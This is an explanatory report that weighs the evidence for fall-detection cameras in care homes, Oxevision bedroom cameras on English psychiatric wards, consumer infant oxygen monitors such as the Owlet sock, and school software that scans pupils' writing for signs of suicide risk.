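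The registry lists the trial's status as "unknown", which means the study has passed its expected completion date and nobody has confirmed its status for two years. SafelyYou's *A Comprehensive Fall Prevention System for Memory Care*, the registration of a second randomised study with 300 participants, has the same status. No results from either trial seem to have been published by early December 2026. The trials may have stopped early or never started properly, so the lack of results is not evidence that the cameras failed. But buyers still have to rely on company-linked pilots, although the company had planned two randomised trials of the system.

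Capstick and colleagues recommend that future evaluations randomise which homes get the lamps, or the order in which homes start. The Lancashire scheme came close to this by accident, since its homes started at different times between July 2024 and November 2025. Randomising the order among homes with adequate Wi-Fi would have taken little effort and provided a comparison group with a similar history of falls.

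## Cameras in the bedrooms of psychiatric wards

Patients on English psychiatric wards have not always had a choice about the camera in their bedroom, unlike care home residents in Lancashire, who could choose whether staff saw full images of them, stick figures or nothing. The camera is part of a system called Oxevision, made by Oxehealth (now called LIO). Half of England's mental health trusts, the NHS organisations that run these wards, have used Oxevision, according to BBC News' *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units*.

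### What the camera does

An infrared camera sits in a secure housing on the bedroom wall. Software uses its images to measure the patient's pulse and breathing rate and track the patient's location. *Non-contact monitoring to support care in acute inpatient mental health* (Ndebele, Wright and colleagues, 2023) explains that staff get an alert when someone has spent a long time in the bathroom or a doorway, where the risk of self-harm is higher. They also get a warning when several people are in one bedroom. Each hospital can choose which alerts its staff receive, according to Bindmans, a law firm that represents campaigners against the system.

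Staff see this information on tablets and at the nurses' station. They can watch clear video for up to 15 seconds while taking a pulse or breathing reading, but after an alert they see only blurred video.

The bathroom alert goes off when a patient hasn't come back into view within a set time, which was five minutes in an incident that one healthcare assistant described. A carer then has to find out whether the patient is in danger or having a shower.

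One purpose of the system is to let patients sleep. Staff on acute psychiatric wards check every patient hourly or every 15 minutes through the night to make sure they are safe and breathing. *Introducing artificial intelligence in acute psychiatric inpatient care* (Barrera and colleagues, 2020) notes that these checks can disturb sleep and so hinder recovery. *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology for patients* (Dewa, Broyd and colleagues, 2023) cites research linking such checks to insomnia, agitation, aggression and suicidal behaviour, so the checks may themselves put patients at risk.

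Hourly checks can also leave a patient alone for most of an hour. Hospitals hoped that alerts between checks would reduce self-harm and, on wards for older people, falls.

### Self-harm on four wards in Coventry

Most of the evidence on self-harm comes from the study by Ndebele and colleagues at a psychiatric hospital in Coventry. They compared two acute wards that had Oxevision, one for women and one for men, with two similar wards that did not. They counted self-harm in bedrooms and the attached bathrooms in 2018, before the cameras were in use, and again in 2019. They counted incidents involving ligatures separately, because ligatures are involved in about three-quarters of suicides on psychiatric wards.

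| Incidents per 1,000 occupied bed days | 2018 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All self-harm, wards with cameras | 8.89 | 6.94 | −22% |
| All self-harm, comparison wards | 9.07 | 12.63 | +39% |
| Ligature incidents, wards with cameras | 5.01 | 3.61 | −28% |
| Ligature incidents, comparison wards | 5.14 | 7.10 | +38% |
| Ligature incidents in bathrooms, wards with cameras | 1.41 | 0.48 | −66% |
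| Ligature incidents in bathrooms, comparison wards | 1.77 | 1.86 | +5% |

Oxehealth's *Contactless patient monitoring to support care in acute inpatient mental health* reports that Oxevision helped staff to reduce self-harm by 44%. But self-harm on the two wards with cameras fell by only 22%, which was not statistically significant. The 44% comes from comparing them with two wards without cameras. The wards with cameras ended the study at 78% of their starting rate and the others at 139%, and 78 is 44% less than 139. If self-harm on the comparison wards had stayed level, the reduction would have been 22%.

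Adjusting for the rise in self-harm on the comparison wards is the right method if the cause would also have affected the wards with cameras, for example if more severely ill patients were arriving across the hospital. The adjustment is misleading if the cause was particular to one ward, such as an experienced manager leaving.

Ndebele and colleagues interviewed ward managers to look for such causes. Their calculation also allowed for a few patients accounting for many incidents, and with that adjustment the 44% was statistically significant. But whole wards can also change from year to year, and two wards in each group are too few to separate those changes from the effect of the cameras.

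The bathroom figures are the most persuasive because the system has an alert for long stays there, and because the result doesn't depend on the comparison wards getting worse. In the rest of the bedroom, ligature incidents fell by 13% on the wards with cameras and rose by 55% on the others. But on 42 nearly full beds, the bathroom rates amount to only about 21 incidents in the first year and seven in the second, so one or two patients could explain much of the drop.

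The system was also off in many rooms, because only 67% of patients on the women's ward and 76% on the men's consented, but the researchers counted self-harm by everyone. If patients without cameras were as likely to harm themselves as the rest, a 44% reduction across the ward would require a reduction of about 60% among those with cameras. That seems a lot to expect from a bathroom alert and occasional remote checks, though staff may have become more watchful in general.

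Other features of the study could have hidden or exaggerated a benefit. All 15 staff who answered a questionnaire said the system had revealed incidents they would otherwise have missed, which could have increased the recorded total. But the count left out self-harm elsewhere on the ward, so it would not show whether some patients had harmed themselves away from the camera instead.

Two of the four authors worked for Oxehealth and declared a financial interest in it. The other two worked for the NHS trust, whose senior managers had already agreed to introduce the system. The study had no grant, and Oxehealth and the trust paid for the authors' time.

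### Night checks, falls and the financial case

Barrera and colleagues tested remote night checks on a men's acute ward and reported no adverse events. *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, a systematic review by Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues (2024), reports that the test covered 17,299 checks over about 755 patient-nights. This is useful evidence that the checks were practical, but weak evidence about rare disasters. Even with no events in 755 patient-nights, the true rate could be as high as one event per 250 patient-nights, or about 30 a year on a full 20-bed ward.

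Ndebele and colleagues cite a study of a dementia hospital where bedroom falls at night dropped by 48%. An economic model described by Griffiths and colleagues gives an interval of 16% to 88% for that reduction, so the benefit could be modest or very large.

In the same model, Oxevision costs a typical acute ward for adults £29,457 a year and saves an estimated £122,891 before that cost is deducted. About £103,000 of the savings comes from fewer hours of one-to-one observation. Less self-harm contributes only £12,578, even though the model assumes that the whole 44% reduction is real.

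A surveillance technology company funded that work. Its financial case for the system depends mostly on staff spending less time with patients, but the maker's guidance and marketing describe the system as an addition to staff care. Griffiths and colleagues say it is unclear how those two aims fit together. Some patients would welcome fewer hours with someone sitting beside them, since constant observation is intrusive too. But a hospital that cuts those hours is replacing some of its staff care with a camera.

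### What the independent reviews concluded

Griffiths and colleagues, in the journal BMC Medicine, found 32 studies of surveillance technology on psychiatric wards, nine of them about Oxevision. They rated eight of the nine as low quality, and the same eight had conflicts of interest. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that surveillance technologies were improving safety or reducing costs.

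The review team included five researchers with personal experience of mental health care or of supporting someone through it, who took part in every stage. Some of them were in touch with patient groups, so they may have had doubts about the technology from the start. But most of the conflicts of interest appear in the papers' own declarations, and the reviewers rated quality with a standard checklist. They excluded dementia wards, so their conclusion doesn't cover the study of falls there.

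The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, commissioned a separate review from the consultancy SQW. CQC's *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025) covers 68 documents and 11 interviews. SQW found limited evidence that these systems reduce self-harm, most of it from one study that reports the same figures as the Coventry research. One trust reported using restraint 26% less on four psychiatric intensive care units. But patients' accounts suggested that the technology could increase self-harm or change its form.

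The CQC published this review in August 2025, but SQW had reported the findings in March 2024, months before Griffiths and colleagues published their review. Both reviews rely largely on the same few studies, so the CQC review is not a newer check on Griffiths and colleagues' conclusion, although its publication date can make it look like one.

Health Technology Wales' *Non-contact, room-based monitoring for people receiving inpatient mental health services* (2024) lists only the Coventry study and two economic evaluations, all from the same trust and research team. The Welsh researchers wanted evidence from other places, preferably from randomised trials. A study of five trusts might have supplied some of it, but the journal had retracted it because its authors had not declared that they worked for Oxehealth. This omission doesn't prove the data were wrong, but hospitals can no longer rely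 on the paper. Health Technology Wales decided not to take the topic to a full appraisal.

The Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry, is investigating more than 2,000 deaths of people under the care of mental health services in Essex between 2000 and 2023. It gave two experts 50 research papers and asked them to assess the science behind Oxevision, according to a July 2026 transcript (Lampard Inquiry, 2026). GMJ News' *Mental Health Monitoring Tech Lacks Clinical Evidence, UK Inquiry Finds* (2026) reports expert testimony that no peer-reviewed clinical trial had shown the system to prevent harm. Despite the headline, this was testimony, not a finding of the inquiry.

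The reviews do not establish whether Oxevision reduces self-harm. A trial could answer more of this question if researchers randomly chose which wards switched on the alerts, counted self-harm everywhere on each ward and recorded how staff responded. Ndebele and colleagues did not report how many alerts went off, how many were false or how quickly staff came.

### Living with the camera

BBC News reports that campaigners told the Lampard Inquiry many patients found the system "intrusive" and "undignified". *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?*, an article for doctors, describes patients who chose to sleep in a bathroom or corridor rather than their bedroom. Sleeping in the bathroom could also set off the alert for a long stay, so the patient would lose a night's rest and staff would go to someone who was only trying to avoid the camera.

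A camera may be especially distressing on a psychiatric ward because some patients already believe someone is watching them. Griffiths and colleagues describe a focus group of 12 patients on a women's psychiatric intensive care unit, held before staff installed the system in the seclusion room. One patient feared the camera would give off harmful rays, and another feared it would control her. Campaigners also warn that cameras can retraumatise people who have been abused.

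Nobody has good figures for how common these reactions are. Eleven of the 12 patients who answered the Coventry questionnaire felt reassured about their safety. Six thought the system could improve their privacy and four disagreed. Patients who refused the camera would have had little experience of it, so the questionnaire may have missed those most opposed to it. Campaigners' testimonies probably have the opposite bias, because people with bad experiences have more reason to come forward.

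The best independent evidence on patients' experience comes from Broadmoor, a high-secure psychiatric hospital, where Dewa and colleagues interviewed 12 patients and 12 staff. This was the only Oxevision study that Griffiths and colleagues rated as high quality and free of conflicts of interest. Most interviewees found the system acceptable, but patients also described anxiety, paranoia and embarrassment at being watched.

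The campaigners Porter and Edwards criticised that study. Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues (2026) replied in *A response to "Surveillance is not safety"* that patients disliked being watched by people too. Some worried about how physical checks affected their sleep and mood. Without the camera, a member of staff looks through the door window several times a night. Some patients may reasonably prefer the camera, while others would rather have a person look in, so a single policy for the whole ward will suit only some of them.

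### Why contact is part of safety

A patient who is planning suicide can have a normal pulse and steady breathing. Staff learn about such plans mainly by talking to patients and noticing changes in them, and patients are more likely to confide in someone they trust. NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* therefore treats getting to know patients and building rapport as central to keeping them safe. A conversation can also calm someone before they do anything that would set off an alert.

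The staff who praised Oxevision in Coventry described using it alongside their own judgment. One nurse felt uneasy about a patient after an ordinary check, looked at the video, saw her preparing to harm herself and went in. A healthcare assistant took a bathroom alert seriously because the patient was known to be at high risk. A ward manager said staff had combined the alerts with intuition and their knowledge of the patient. All three accounts support the camera, but they also show how much its value depended on staff knowing their patients.

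Griffiths and colleagues report campaigners' fears that cameras will lead to fewer staff and less one-to-one contact. Using a camera instead of glancing at a sleeping patient removes little contact, but it also saves little time. Another economic model in their review assumes that each patient on an acute ward has about 12 night checks of 23 seconds, and that the system cuts this time by 41%. On a typical 16-bed ward, that would save staff about half an hour a night in total. Larger savings have to come from reducing one-to-one observation, where the loss of contact could be serious.

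Staff may also check patients less carefully because a camera is there. Parasuraman and colleagues measured this kind of complacency, known as automation complacency, in their flight simulator. SQW's review for the CQC identified a risk that relying too much on the technology could lead to unsafe practices. Complacency would be hard to spot on these wards, since a tablet showing no alerts looks the same whether the patient is asleep or in danger that the software can't detect.

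### Deaths in rooms with cameras

Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry* reports that campaigners have told the Lampard Inquiry that staff relied on the cameras instead of human checks, and that some patients died as a result. At the start of its October 2025 hearings on the camera system, Oxevision, the inquiry warned listeners that witnesses would refer to inquests involving rooms with the system (Lampard Inquiry, *Transcript of Hearing 14 October 2025*, 2025). The inquiry has not yet published findings on the campaigners' claim.

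A death in a room with a camera doesn't by itself show that the camera contributed. Half of England's trusts have used the system, so some patients would have died in such rooms even if it made no difference to safety. To judge the camera's part in a death, investigators need to know whether it was on, whether it raised an alert, when staff saw the alert, whether anyone went to the room, and whether staff had missed an in-person check.

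The remedy would depend on the answer. If the software gave no alert, it may need to detect more, or staff may need to check that patient more often. If staff cleared the alert without going to the room, a more sensitive camera would not have helped, and the hospital would need to look at its rules, training and staffing. If nobody did the usual check because the system was quiet, the hospital might have been safer without the camera. Who is responsible is partly a legal question, but the hospital would also need to know the sequence of events to prevent another death.

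Participants in the Broadmoor study said the system failed to detect that a patient's condition was getting worse before the patient died. Dewa and colleagues concluded that the system needed to detect deterioration more accurately. The account comes from interviews rather than an investigation of the death, so it can't show whether a person checking the room would have noticed in time.

The inquiry has also had trouble getting evidence. Its chair, Baroness Lampard, said she was "extremely dissatisfied" when the Essex trust submitted a statement about Oxevision just before a hearing on the subject, according to BBC News' *Inquiry 'extremely dissatisfied' with health trust*.

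### Consent and the 2025 principles

Consent is difficult on a psychiatric ward because some patients are too ill to decide and others may fear the consequences of refusing. In the Coventry study, a carer or the ward's consultant psychiatrist could advise on what a patient without capacity would have wanted, and staff asked again once the patient regained capacity. The campaigners' open letter *Stop the rollout of Oxevision and invasive video surveillance in psychiatric hospitals* objects that other wards keep every bedroom under 24-hour surveillance without continuing consent or an assessment of each patient's risk.

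NHS England published eight principles for digital technology on psychiatric wards in February 2025. Staff should always seek consent from patients who can give it, and regularly review the use of the technology with them. If a patient can't consent and nobody has legal authority to do so for them, staff must follow a formal process to decide what is in the patient's best interests. Hospitals must never apply a technology to every patient on a ward as a "blanket approach".

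The principles also rule out introducing technology specifically to reduce the time staff spend with patients. A hospital that claims a system frees up staff time should test the claim and check whether staff then spend that time with patients. Where there is little good evidence for a product, NHS England recommends a trial and an independent evaluation before a full rollout. That advice applies to Oxevision, but many trusts had bought the system before NHS England issued it.

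NSUN, a network run by people who have used mental health services, called the principles "vague and disappointing" because trusts don't have to follow them. That is a fair criticism, although trusts must still obey the human rights and data protection laws behind the principles. CQC's *Brief guide* explains that its inspectors can also examine how trusts obtain consent or decide what is in a patient's best interests. In February 2025, the charity Rethink Mental Illness updated *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units* (2023) to call for trusts to pause the system until they could show they were following the principles.

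North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare NHS Trust (2025) reviewed its pilot wards against all eight principles and set out to recommend improvements. Leicestershire Partnership NHS Trust (2025) said in reply to an information request that it no longer had the system by May 2025 and that its pilot on one ward had ended in January, before the principles appeared.

The clearest change came in Essex after a patient complained. In March 2026 the health service ombudsman ordered the trust to compensate her for failings in its use of Oxevision and to change its policy. *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), an account by the campaign Stop Oxevision based partly on documents released by the inquiry, reports that the trust considered pausing the system but kept it with new controls, and that cameras now stay off unless a patient gives informed consent.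 A 2025 review had already found only "limited assurance" about how the trust handled consent.

Patients have a more meaningful choice if staff ask them before turning a camera on than if they have to object to one that is already running. But some bedrooms on a ward will then send alerts and others won't. Staff must know which rooms have working cameras, because a lack of alerts from a room without one is no evidence that the patient is safe. The patients who refuse may also be among those most at risk, and they will need as many in-person checks as they had before.

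Some groups want to go further. NSUN's *the Lampard Inquiry, Oxevision, and the risks of for-profit surveillance tech* (2026) argues that hospitals should stop using the system everywhere at once. EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* reports that on 20 October 2026, lawyers for bereaved families urged the Lampard Inquiry to recommend suspending the system across England. The maker replied that the system had helped staff respond to safety incidents.

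Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026) reports that Baroness Lampard has said she will make interim recommendations if she finds problems that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety". No recommendation on Oxevision seems to have appeared by early December. If Oxevision were suspended, wards that now do some night checks by camera would have to do more of them in person, so they would need enough night staff before they switched the cameras off.

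## Wearable monitors for healthy babies at home

Many parents buy monitors to check on their sleeping babies at night. *Home Cardiorespiratory Monitoring in Infants at Risk for Sudden Infant Death Syndrome* lists sensors built into socks, leg bands, buttons and nappy clips, all of which can send an alarm to a parent's phone.

Many of these parents are afraid of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), in which an apparently healthy baby dies before the age of one and an autopsy, an investigation of the scene and a review of the medical history don't explain why. *Sudden Infant Death Syndrome on Facebook*, a study of mothers' online discussions, found that mothers recommended monitors to one another to cope with that fear. They mentioned the Owlet, a monitor worn as a sock, 112 times.

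### What the sensors measure

The current Owlet model, the Dream Sock, shines light through the baby's foot to measure pulse and blood oxygen. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Owlet Dream Sock*, the sock calculates a new reading every second from the previous ten seconds of data. A base station lights up and sounds an alarm if oxygen falls below a fixed limit of 80% or the pulse leaves a fixed range of 50 to 220 beats a minute. The oxygen limit is well below the 90% that doctors treat as low, which should reduce false alarms but delays the warning. The sock gives no reading when the baby moves too much.

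Other monitors use a motion sensor on the chest or belly to detect breathing. They can miss a blocked airway, because a baby struggling for air may still be moving their chest. An oxygen sensor can detect the resulting fall in oxygen.

### The theory behind home monitoring

Home monitors spread because doctors had seen long pauses in breathing and slow heart rates in babies at higher risk of SIDS. According to NICHD's *Study Raises Questions About Relationship Between SIDS & Events Detected by Home Monitors* (2001), researchers assumed that someone who detected such an event could interrupt it and prevent a death. HealthDay's *Value of Home Infant Monitors Questioned* reports that the US National Institutes of Health recommended home monitoring for high-risk babies in 1986.

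The Collaborative Home Infant Monitoring Evaluation (CHIME) tested part of that theory. Ramanathan, Corwin and colleagues followed 1,079 babies from five US cities between 1994 and 1998, and reported the results in *Cardiorespiratory events recorded on home monitors*. Of these babies, 306 were healthy and born at full term. The others were premature, had a sibling who had died of SIDS, or had already had an episode that seemed life-threatening. The monitors recorded breathing and heart rate at home during the first six months after birth.

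In 718,358 hours, the monitors recorded 6,993 events that crossed the usual alarm thresholds, about one per 100 hours. These events occurred in 41% of the babies and were common even in the healthy ones. The monitors also recorded 653 extreme events, in 10% of the babies. Among babies born at term, high-risk babies were about as likely as healthy ones to have an extreme event.

Premature babies had a higher risk of extreme events, but only until about three weeks after their due date. SIDS is most common later, between two and six months of age in babies born at term. Ramanathan and colleagues concluded that the events were probably not immediate precursors of SIDS. *A perspective on SIDS pathogenesis* adds that fewer than 10% of babies who died of SIDS had an earlier apparently life-threatening episode.

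CHIME was far too small to test whether monitors prevent deaths, since only about one baby in 1,000 dies suddenly. But it badly weakened the reason to expect that they do. HealthDay quoted the writer of an accompanying editorial, who thought the study justified "a severe curtailing" of home monitoring.

False alarms were another problem with the older machines. *Home documented monitoring of cardiorespiratory pattern* followed 88 healthy babies and found that every alarm was false. Loose leads caused 83% of them, and the other 17% were for pauses in breathing or slow heart rates that had not happened.

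### How accurate the newer monitors are

Christopher Bonafide's team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia compared two consumer baby monitors, the Owlet Smart Sock 2 and the Baby Vida, with a hospital oxygen monitor. The 30 patients were six months old or younger and not critically ill, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Each wore the hospital monitor on one foot and the consumer monitors, one at a time, on the other. The Owlet detected low oxygen inconsistently. The Baby Vida never detected it and sometimes showed a falsely low pulse.

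Owlet's chief executive, Kurt Workman, replied in a Reuters Health article by Linda Carroll that the most accurate comparison is with blood drawn from an artery. He said the company's sensor had performed well within international standards on that test. His objection is fair when two readings differ slightly, but weaker when a monitor misses low oxygen completely.

More recent research also found missed events. In *Diagnostic accuracy of an over-the-counter infant pulse oximeter for cardiorespiratory events*, Travers, Nakhmani and colleagues (2025) put a consumer monitor on 66 hospitalised babies in Alabama for 48 hours, alongside the usual hospital equipment. They looked for episodes of at least three seconds in which heart rate fell below 50 beats per minute or oxygen saturation fell below 80%, the limits that set off the Dream Sock's alarm.

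| | Share of episodes detected, smoothed data | Share of episodes detected, raw data |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate below 50 | 6% | 39% |
| Oxygen below 80% | 14% | 74% |

False alarms were rare. Specificity, the share of normal results that the monitor correctly identifies as normal, was above 99% for everything except raw oxygen data, where it was 96%.

The FDA's summary almost certainly describes the same study, with 66 babies in the same age range monitored for 48 hours. It reports specificity of 100% for slow heart rate and 99.86% for low oxygen, and concludes that the risk of false alarms is low. It doesn't report sensitivity, so readers can't tell how many episodes the monitor missed.

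The low sensitivity may overstate the problem for healthy babies at home. Most of the babies in the study were premature, and half weighed 1.93 kilograms or less, while the FDA cleared the sock for babies of at least six pounds (2.7 kilograms). Smoothing also hides very short dips, many of which may be harmless. The monitor detected a larger share of longer episodes, which are probably more dangerous.

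The tests of the sock's readings provide less evidence about emergencies. In 35 babies at home, its oxygen readings typically differed from a medical monitor's by about two percentage points, but healthy babies seldom have dangerously low oxygen. Deliberately lowering a baby's oxygen would be unethical, so Owlet tested the sock at lower levels on the hands of 18 healthy adults, and it also passed that test. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Smart infant monitors* (2025) describes a separate study of 21 premature or small babies, in which an earlier Owlet model agreed closely with a hospital monitor overall but became less accurate when oxygen was low or the baby moved.

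Monitors that detect breathing movements can be inaccurate and slow. *The Accuracy of a Commercial Wearable Neonatal Home‐Monitoring Device* (Noone, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the Goldilocks Suit, a vest with a motion sensor, on a mannequin attached to a ventilator. At one setting, the device detected breathing in every trial and its absence in 94%. At the shallowest setting, only 3% of its detections were correct. Alerts came 30 to 82 seconds after breathing stopped, partly because the software works in 30-second windows. A mannequin's chest may not move like a baby's, but the delay would matter in an emergency. The manufacturer is among the research team's affiliations, so the unfavourable results are unlikely to reflect bias against the product.

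### What the FDA cleared

Owlet announced the Dream Sock's clearance on 9 November 2023, according to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM, 2023). Fierce Biotech's *Dream come true* notes that the alerts had previously got the company into trouble with the FDA. The clearance created a new device category for monitors that parents can buy without a prescription to measure a baby's pulse and oxygen.

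The FDA concluded that the sock's probable benefits outweighed its probable risks for healthy babies aged one to 18 months. The benefits it listed were continuous readings without a clinician and more information for parents. It did not find that the sock saves lives, and its summary states that the sock does not detect or reduce SIDS or other sudden unexpected deaths, or replace adult supervision or safe sleep practices. The sock is meant to alert parents to abnormal readings only when it has enough data.

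In a simulation, Owlet tested how 20 untrained caregivers responded to alerts. All of them went to the baby and dealt with the cause of the alert. This shows that people understand the alarm, but these caregivers were awake and taking part in a test. A parent who has been woken by several false alarms may respond more slowly.

### How many families would be alarmed for each death

Sudden unexpected infant death includes SIDS, accidental suffocation in bed and deaths of unknown cause. The US rate in 2024 was 93.6 per 100,000 births, or about one baby in 1,070, according to *Trends in SUID Rates by Cause of Death, 1990–2024* (2024), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

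Suppose every baby wears a monitor that detects and averts every one of these deaths, and one family in ten has at least one false alert during the first year. For each death averted, about 107 other families would be alarmed for nothing. The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, because Owlet describes its false alerts as few but does not publish a rate per family. The result changes in proportion:

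| Families with at least one false alert in the first year | Families alarmed for each death averted |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 107 |
| 50% | 534 |
| All | 1,067 |

The FDA's summary doesn't specify what counted as one result, so the specificity of 99.86% can't be used to tell which row is closest. The remaining 0.14% would mean about five false alerts a year for a family if each result covered one hour of a ten-hour night, but about five a night if each covered a separate ten-second reading.

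Owlet also says its low-oxygen alerts had a high positive predictive value in the study of 35 babies at home. But each baby wore the monitors for only two hours, according to Contemporary Pediatrics, which makes about 70 hours in total. CHIME's older monitors recorded one event per 100 hours, so the study probably included few real emergencies, if any.

Saving one baby's life would justify frightening even 107 families. The leading monitors cost $250 to $400 each, according to Contemporary Pediatrics, so giving one to 1,070 babies would cost roughly $270,000 to $430,000, not counting unnecessary trips to the doctor. Many health systems would consider that good value for preventing a death. The base rate alone is therefore not a decisive argument against monitors. The number of deaths they could avert matters more.

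### Why a monitor would not avert every death

Erck Lambert, Parks and colleagues examined 4,861 sudden unexpected infant deaths in the US from 2020 to 2024 (*Characteristics of Sudden Unexpected Infant Deaths*). At least 73% involved an unsafe sleep factor, such as soft bedding or a shared bed. Investigators attributed 19% to suffocation, most often by soft objects or loose bedding.

An oxygen monitor probably has its best chance of saving a baby who is suffocating, because the baby's oxygen should fall before the heart stops. A parent who woke at once could pull away a blanket, but only if the monitor got a reading while the baby struggled and the parent arrived in time. Removing the blanket before bedtime avoids that danger without an alarm. An adult who has rolled onto the baby after drinking or taking drugs may sleep through the alarm.

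Most of the other deaths remained unexplained, and nobody knows whether those babies had abnormal readings early enough for a parent to help. *Sleep-Related Infant Deaths* (Moon, Carlin and Hand, 2022) describes a widely accepted model in which SIDS occurs when a vulnerable baby meets a hazard at a critical stage of development. The vulnerability often includes a reduced ability to wake up, so a parent's touch might not rouse the baby even when the alarm works. A sudden heart rhythm disturbance could also leave a parent too little time to help.

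A randomised trial could measure the benefit, but it would need about 50,000 babies in each group to reliably detect a halving of the death rate. Moon and colleagues say there are no randomised trials on SIDS or other sleep-related deaths.

Owlet says it has monitored more than 1.3 million babies. At the current US rate, about 1,200 babies in a group that size would die suddenly in their first year, so data on the company's customers could in principle provide useful evidence. But a lower death rate among them would not prove that the sock worked, because families who can spend $300 on one probably had a lower risk to begin with. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, covered 69% of the babies who died but only 39% of births in the areas studied.

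### Do monitors make parents less careful?

The American Academy of Pediatrics (2022) does not recommend home heart and breathing monitors for preventing SIDS. It gives this advice its highest grade, A, the same as its advice to put babies to sleep on their backs. That grade can be misleading, because researchers have not shown either that monitors prevent SIDS or that they fail to.

The academy also worries about parents' behaviour. Guideline Central's *Sleep-Related Infant Deaths*, which sets out the recommendations, warns that products claiming to make sleep safer may produce "a false sense of security and complacency". For example, a parent might let a baby sleep face down, expecting the sock to sound an alarm if anything went wrong. A commentator on the guidance made the same point about safe sleep practices in CBS News (2022).

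This could do harm. The rate of sudden unexpected death fell by 39% between 1990 and 1999, which Erck Lambert and colleagues attribute to safe-sleep advice and campaigns. If a monitor prevented a tenth of deaths, an 11% rise in the underlying risk would cancel the benefit.

There is very little direct evidence that monitors change how parents put babies to bed. In an Owlet study cited by Contemporary Pediatrics, 18% of caregivers using the company's monitoring sock did not follow safe sleep practices. Owning a monitor therefore doesn't guarantee that parents follow them, but the study had no comparison group of parents without one. Many parents without monitors also ignore safe sleep advice, and anxious parents who buy a monitor might be more careful than average.

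Researchers could test whether monitors lead to more unsafe sleep by giving them to randomly chosen families and checking how the babies slept. This would be much easier than testing for an effect on deaths. About 275 families in each group would be enough to detect a rise in unsafe sleep from 18% to 28%.

False reassurance could also delay treatment. Bonafide told Reuters Health he was concerned that parents might trust a monitor when their baby was sick. The FDA also lists the risk that parents who rely too much on the sock may not seek help despite obvious symptoms, which would be automation bias.

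### Parents' sleep and anxiety

Manufacturers mostly sell these monitors as a source of information and peace of mind, and parents who use them report getting both. In a 2017 Owlet survey of 5,125 caregivers, 94% said they slept better with the sock and 96% said they felt less anxious.

Those figures probably overstate the effect. The respondents were people who used the sock, so the survey may have missed parents who gave up on it after too many alarms. It also had no comparison group, and parents often sleep better anyway as a baby gets older. Noone and colleagues note that the studies reporting such high satisfaction had links to manufacturers, while other reports warn that monitors can cause fear and self-doubt. A fair test would randomly assign some families a monitor and measure everyone's sleep.

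Still, better sleep for parents would be a benefit even if the sock never prevented a death. It might also make the baby safer. Moon and colleagues warn that tired parents can accidentally fall asleep with a baby, which is especially dangerous on a sofa. But a monitor doesn't have to be accurate to reassure parents. A sock that always showed normal readings might help them sleep just as well, as long as the baby was healthy.

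### Babies with heart or lung disease

For some babies, dangerous changes in oxygen or heart rate are common enough to justify a monitor. If one baby in 20 had an emergency that a monitor could detect, and one in ten of the other families had a false alert, only about two families would have a false alert for each real emergency. Doctors can also tell these babies' parents what a reading means for their child and what to do about it.

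Herrick, Passarella and colleagues (2022) report that about half of extremely premature babies have bronchopulmonary dysplasia, a chronic lung disease, and that a quarter of those go home with a prescription for oxygen. University of Utah Health's *Are Wearable Baby Monitors Safe for Sleep?* advises against routine monitoring of healthy babies but makes an exception for babies with conditions like this, provided they use a medical-grade monitor under a doctor's guidance. Owlet's Dream Sock is not for these babies, but the company sells a prescription version, BabySat, that is.

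Owlet bases part of its case for BabySat on babies waiting at home between heart operations. *Accuracy Evaluation of the FDA Cleared BabySat* (2024) cites research in which most of the monitored babies who returned to hospital had conditions linked to deaths in earlier, unmonitored groups. Returning early may well have saved some of them, but comparing them with earlier patients can't show how many.

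Contemporary Pediatrics describes a more direct comparison, a seven-year Oklahoma study of babies with supraventricular tachycardia, which causes episodes of very fast heartbeat. Babies who wore an Owlet sock had more emergency department visits and more phone calls to doctors from their parents, but were no more likely to be admitted to hospital. Those who wore it consistently had shorter hospital stays and better-preserved heart function. Earlier treatment may explain this, though families who use a monitor consistently may also be better at giving medicines on time.

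Alarms are a burden even when a baby needs the monitor. Contemporary Pediatrics cites a median of ten alarms a night among babies with prescribed oxygen monitors, and the parents who answer them usually have to look after the baby the next day too.

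## Software that scans pupils' writing for signs of suicide

American schools use software that scans what pupils write and search for online, and alerts staff when the words suggest suicide, self-harm, bullying or violence. The software can also wake parents at night, though many of these parents don't know it is running. Roughly 1,500 school districts use one such system, Gaggle, to monitor about six million pupils, according to an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press published in The Hechinger Report. A competitor, GoGuardian, sells Beacon, which focuses on suicide, self-harm and threats to others.

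### From a pupil's screen to the front door

GoGuardian's first system matched keywords and produced thousands of irrelevant alerts, according to Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018). The company then added AI to improve its accuracy.

Gaggle uses machine learning to scan pupils' activity day and night, both on school laptops and tablets and in school accounts they open on their own devices. When the software finds a possible problem, it sends a screenshot to a human reviewer. If the reviewer thinks it may be serious, Gaggle alerts the school, and in an emergency it phones school officials. If nobody answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the pupil.

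GoGuardian says its Beacon software sorts signs of suicide risk into stages such as research, ideation (thinking about suicide) and active planning. A school counsellor in Delaware told Stateline that she gets an email about most alerts and a phone call about the most dangerous ones (*Computer programs monitor students' every word in the name of safety*). Outside school hours, alerts go to someone else, in some districts the police. A product sheet for schools listed human review of active-planning alerts as an optional extra (GoGuardian, 2021).

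Human review isn't standard across the industry. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) examined the websites of 14 companies and found that ten advertised AI and only six advertised a human review team. They list Gaggle as having no such team, which contradicts the newspapers' account, so the count of six may be too low.

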